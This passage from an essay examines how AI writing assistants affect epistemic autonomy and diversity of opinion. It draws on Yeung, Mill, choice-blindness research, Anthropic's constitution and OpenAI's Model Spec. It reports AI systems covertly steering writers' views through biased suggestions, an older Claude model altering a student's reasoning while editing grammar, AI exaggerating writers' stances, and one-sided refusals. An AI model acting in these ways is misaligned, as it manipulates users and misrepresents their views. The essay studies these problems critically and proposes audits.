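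Critics reply that a nudge can leave every option open and still bypass a person's reasoning. Someone who eats salad because it came first in the cafeteria line hasn't considered any reason to eat it. Karen Yeung argued in *'Hypernudge'* (2017) that the problem is worse when the nudges come from software. A cafeteria has the same layout for everyone, but a data-driven system can keep adjusting what each person sees, based on that person's responses and everyone else's. Users can't easily spot a pattern by comparing what they see, because each of them sees something different. Yeung also doubts that privacy notices solve the problem, since few people can work out what they are agreeing to.

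The autocomplete in the laboratory experiments only partly fit Yeung's description of a hypernudge. It responded to every pause and its slant was hidden, but it used no information about the writer beyond the text on the screen. An assistant that uses months of past conversations with the writer could fit the description much more closely.

It is also debatable whether the autocomplete bypassed reasoning. Writers judged whether they agreed with each suggestion, which is a kind of reasoning. But the steering bypassed that reasoning because it happened earlier, in the selection of which arguments to suggest.

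### Three cases from the experiments

The table applies the accounts to three cases: a biased suggestion that shifts a writer's opinion without being noticed, an AI paragraph that a writer prefers even after a warning, and a visible prompt to reconsider a post.

| Account | Unnoticed biased suggestion | AI paragraph preferred after a warning | Visible posting prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning for oneself | Partly lost: the writer judges the arguments but not the selection | Kept for the belief, less clearly for the wording | Kept, and perhaps strengthened by the pause |
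| Endorsement | Kept if the writer need only stand by the opinion; unclear if the writer must also accept how it arose | Apparently kept, depending on what the warning revealed | Kept if the writer agrees with the second thought, lost if the writer gives in unwillingly |
| History | Reduced, because a hidden instruction chose the arguments | Kept for the belief, which came before the AI text | Kept, unless fear or habit does the work |

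The accounts disagree most about biased suggestions. Suppose a writer who was unsure about fracking supports it after using the assistant, and sincerely defends that view when asked. If endorsing a belief is enough for autonomy, the writer's autonomy is intact. On a historical account, the writer has a complaint, though a weaker one than that of the man with the implant, whose beliefs never passed through his judgment.

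In the autocomplete experiments, participants who learned about the bias straight after writing still showed the shift in attitude, which fits both readings. Perhaps they thought the arguments were good regardless of the source, which would be endorsement. Or perhaps they couldn't undo the influence once they knew about it, which is the kind of attitude that worries Mele. Researchers could test this by showing participants the arguments that the assistant had left out. If people then returned to their earlier view, they had been relying on a one-sided selection. It would be hard to deny that the new view was theirs if they kept it after considering the missing arguments.

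The writers in the UK experiment set out their own opinions before they saw the AI's paragraph, so any loss of autonomy would be in what they expressed rather than what they believed. Someone who mildly supports a policy but publishes a text that sounds strongly supportive has still reasoned independently, but the text overstates their support to readers.

A posting prompt reduces epistemic autonomy least on all three accounts because it interrupts openly, supplies no argument or wording, and leaves the draft unchanged. Even so, one participant in the keyboard study resented toning down messages to satisfy the software. That participant kept independent beliefs but did not fully endorse the milder messages.

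A loss of autonomy and a narrowing of speech don't always go together. A moderation prompt can make people say less while respecting their reasoning, whereas people using a biased assistant may say as much as before but form their opinions from ideas it selected without their noticing.

### Is preference after disclosure enough?

The UK writers preferred the AI's paragraph about as often after a warning that AI tends to exaggerate political opinions. This may look like endorsement of the change, because they were informed, could have chosen their own paragraph, and weren't pressured.

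But writers can prefer a paragraph without liking everything in it. The UK writers liked the idea of seeming clearer but not of seeming more extreme. A writer who picks the AI text may be accepting the exaggeration for the sake of clarity. Such a writer has chosen freely but would still rather have the clarity without the exaggeration.

The warning also described only what AI tends to do, not how it had changed each writer's paragraph. A writer could accept that some paragraphs exaggerate, reread their own and still miss a shift that shows up only when ten strangers rate it, such as readers placing its author at 74 instead of 70.

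People can also endorse positions they never chose. In experiments on "choice blindness", Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and colleagues (2012) secretly reversed some of participants' answers to a survey on moral issues. Many participants didn't notice and went on to defend the opposite of what they had said. A writer who reads an AI-written paragraph, likes it and then explains it to a friend might adopt its opinion in the same way.

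A stricter test would show writers how readers are likely to see each version, and offer a third version that is just as clear but keeps the original strength of opinion. Writers who still chose the more extreme text would have meaningfully endorsed it. Some probably would, since people often want to sound surer than they are. The reranking experiment by Röttger and colleagues came close to this test, but its more faithful drafts were also less clear, so it can't show why fewer writers preferred them.

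The standard shouldn't be so strict that ordinary writing fails it. Nobody knows exactly how readers will take a paragraph, and people misrepresent themselves without software too. Readers in the UK experiment also misjudged unassisted writers, though by less. Disclosure therefore needs to tell writers whether readers will understand them more or less accurately with the tool than without it. If writers still preferred the tool after learning this, that would be good evidence that they endorse it. A preference that persists after only a general warning is weaker evidence, though it does count against the idea that writers are simply being fooled.

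### Mill and the value of disagreement

Even if every writer passes the stricter test, the group could still be worse off, because what each person freely chooses to write affects what everyone else gets to read.

John Stuart Mill made the classic argument against silencing opinions in *On Liberty* (1859). A silenced opinion may be true. If it is mostly false, it may still contain some truth that the accepted opinion lacks. Even if it is entirely false, people who never have to answer it will hold the accepted view as a "dead dogma", without knowing the reasons for it. Mill was as worried about custom and social pressure as about state censorship, so his argument applies to any influence that makes dissent rarer, even an unintended one.

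Mill adds that people need to hear opposing arguments from those who believe them and defend them in earnest, not just from their own teachers. A chatbot can list the objections to a policy in seconds, but it can't replace opponents who have something at stake. If those opponents all ask a chatbot to rewrite their objections in the same measured tone, the objections may lose some of the earnestness that Mill thought people needed to hear.

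Mill's argument is about opinions and the reasons for them, so it gives us no reason to object if more petitions use the verb "implement". Mill also accepted that people would agree on more questions as knowledge advanced, so convergence is not always a loss. It matters whether people converge because the evidence persuaded them or because they all saw the same suggestion.

### When everyone improves and the group does worse

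Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026), in *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought*, update Mill's argument with research on cognitive diversity, meaning differences in how people use language, see issues and reason. They argue that groups solve problems better when members think differently, but that LLMs favour the most common patterns in their training data, so people who rely on the same few models will come to write and reason more alike. They think LLMs differ from books and search engines, which mostly supply material that people must work into their own thinking, because an LLM can do the reasoning and phrasing for them.

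Simple arithmetic shows how individual gains can add up to a collective loss. Four people estimate a quantity whose true value is 100, and they guess 80, 88, 112 and 120. Each is wrong by 12 or 20, but their average is exactly right. Now an assistant suggests 110 and everyone adopts it. Each person's error falls to 10, so all four have improved, but the average is now wrong by 10. The general rule, which Scott Page calls the diversity prediction theorem, is

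(error of the average)² = average squared individual error − variance of the guesses

Before the suggestion, the group's squared error is 272 − 272 = 0. Afterwards, it is 100 − 0 = 100, the square of 10. The group's error rises because the assistant reduced variety by more than it reduced individual error.

Nobody in this example has to lose any autonomy. All four could check the suggestion, see that it is better on average than their own guess, and sensibly accept it. The harm comes from their combined choices, as in overfishing, where each boat acts reasonably and the fish stock still collapses.

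The example depends on the original errors cancelling out. If the four had guessed 115, 120, 125 and 140, the same suggestion would have helped both the individuals and the group. The example also applies only where there is a right answer and someone averages the guesses, as in forecasting but not in most political arguments.

The evidence behind the wider claim is uneven. For the advantage of diverse groups, Sourati and colleagues rely partly on work by Lu Hong and Scott Page (2004), in which simulated problem solvers benefited from variety because they got stuck in different places. That result may not hold for real groups such as town councils. Their article is an opinion piece that reviews existing research, including Sourati's own study of writing complexity and the experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, so it doesn't add new evidence that people's thinking has converged. They acknowledge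 that long-term studies have not yet tested how sustained use of LLMs affects people's reasoning.

They also acknowledge that variety has drawbacks. People who share a standard language find it easier to coordinate, and a writer whose dialect attracts prejudice may get a fairer hearing by using the standard language instead.

### How help with writing can serve inquiry

Mill's argument also gives a reason to welcome writing aids. A dissenting opinion helps no one if its holder can't express it or readers can't follow it. With a writing aid, someone who has spotted a real flaw in a housing plan but writes in a third language may be able to explain it well enough for the council to respond. If so, the debate has gained an opinion, even if the prose sounds like everyone else's.

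This reply depends on two claims, one better supported than the other. AI makes most writing clearer to readers, but neither the Change.org study nor the conversation experiments showed that it brings in people who would otherwise have stayed silent.

The benefit also depends on whether the text expresses the newcomer's own view. If a tool helps a hundred hesitant people speak but gives most of them the same three arguments, more people join the debate but few new arguments are added. A tool that first asks what the person thinks and then helps with the wording would serve inquiry better. It would also support autonomy better under the accounts of it, because the writer would have done the thinking before the model supplied any words.

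### What Anthropic and OpenAI promise

Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) set out Anthropic's intentions for its Claude models in *Claude's Constitution*. They write that Claude should try to "protect the epistemic autonomy and rational agency of the user", for example by offering balanced perspectives and being wary of promoting its own views. They reason that, because Claude talks with so many people, nudging them towards its views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. They list "a homogenization of views" among the outcomes to avoid.

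In the document, Askell and colleagues also accept that people can depend on an AI in a healthy way, as they do on a good doctor or an encyclopedia, if the source is reliable and their trust is sensitive to that reliability. This is close to Fricker's view of testimony. They treat it as a red flag for manipulation if Claude is influencing someone in a way that it would be uncomfortable disclosing, or that would upset the person if they found out. This rule of thumb resembles Christman's test.

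They are more concrete about editing. A user who asks for help with an essay's flow probably doesn't want radical changes, so Claude shouldn't alter the content. The older Claude model that reversed a student's reasoning while fixing grammar clearly failed by that standard.

Biased autocomplete is a harder case. Anthropic's definition of deception includes misleading people with "selective emphasis" or technically true statements, which seems to cover accurate but one-sided suggestions. But the honesty rules apply only to Claude's own sincere assertions, so it can write a persuasive essay on request. A suggestion that begins "In my view" is written in the user's voice, so it is unclear whose assertion it is. Companies that build products on Claude are also allowed to change its even-handed defaults on political topics, but not to use deceptive tactics that could harm users. Reasonable people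 could disagree about whether a writing tool with a hidden slant breaks that rule.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* includes a commitment to avoid "steering users with an agenda" in its summary of the document. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) rules out using OpenAI's models for manipulation or "for undermining human autonomy". It also calls refusing to discuss a polarizing topic "itself a form of agenda", and says a model should argue for any point on a spectrum of opinion when a user asks. The one-sided refusals that auditors have found would generally conflict with this, unless another rule prohibited the content.

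The Model Spec also forbids a model from covertly pursuing goals in ways that materially affect its content, unless someone with the authority to do so explicitly instructs it to. That person can be an app's developer rather than the user. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, a user asks what it believes, and the model argues against affirmative action. OpenAI notes that the user may not know about the instruction, and that some intentional deception would violate its separate usage policies. The hidden instructions in the autocomplete experiments worked similarly.

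OpenAI is stricter about its own products. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), it says it will never use system messages, the instructions it adds to a conversation, to intentionally compromise objectivity in products such as ChatGPT. OpenAI updated the Model Spec again on August 18, 2026. Its summary of the changes in *Model Release Notes* covers teenagers, false premises, the model's limits and unspecified small edits, but mentions no change to the rules on steering.

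Most of these promises are about what a company or model tries to do, but the audits mainly found slants that apparently nobody had requested. A company could avoid every intentional slant and still offer an "improve" button that shifts most posts about gun control in one direction.

### How anyone could check

Both companies admit that their models don't always behave as described, and Anthropic says it will report departures in its system cards, the documents it publishes about its models. The available evidence on compliance is too coarse to detect this kind of steering. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested OpenAI's models on 596 short conversations covering 225 points in the Model Spec, which is fewer than three conversations per point. GPT-5 Thinking graded the answers from 1 to 7, and only a 6 or 7 counted as compliant. Compliance ranged from 72% for GPT-4o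 to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking. GPT-5.4 Thinking, the newest model tested, scored 87%. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because they don't reflect how often each situation arises or how much it matters.

*SpecEval* (2025), an outside audit, tested 16 models from six companies. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 84% on Anthropic's constitution at the time, and GPT-4.1 averaged 79% on OpenAI's rules but scored lower on avoiding political manipulation. These models and documents are now out of date, so the audit is more useful as an example of independent testing than as a judgment of either company.

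A deeper limitation of pass-or-fail grading is that it can miss a directional bias. For example, a careful grader might accept each of a thousand edits as faithful, even though on average they make posts one point more favourable to a policy on a 100-point scale. Only the average over many texts reveals this bias. If the change in perceived stance has a standard deviation of 15 points across texts (an invented but plausible figure), the 95% margin of error falls to one point only with about 860 texts on that topic, since 1.96 × 15 / √860 is roughly 1.

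A convincing test would therefore start with a large set of human texts on each topic, split equally between the two sides. The company or an auditor would run them through the actual product, including its hidden instructions, and have readers rate the originals and the edits without knowing which were which. They would then need to publish the average shift in stance, the change in spread, and the number of texts that switched sides. A company could commit in advance to the largest shift it would tolerate, so it couldn't redefine success afterwards.

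That would show whether the tool preserves expressed views. To learn whether it changes what people believe, a company could give the feature to a random half of consenting users and survey both halves privately some months later. To test endorsement directly, it could show users how readers are likely to interpret an edit and record whether they keep it. It could also test trust by making suggestions less balanced for some volunteers and checking whether they accept fewer of them. The autocomplete experiments suggest that acceptance might hardly change, in which case users' trust would not be the kind that Anthropic describes as healthy.
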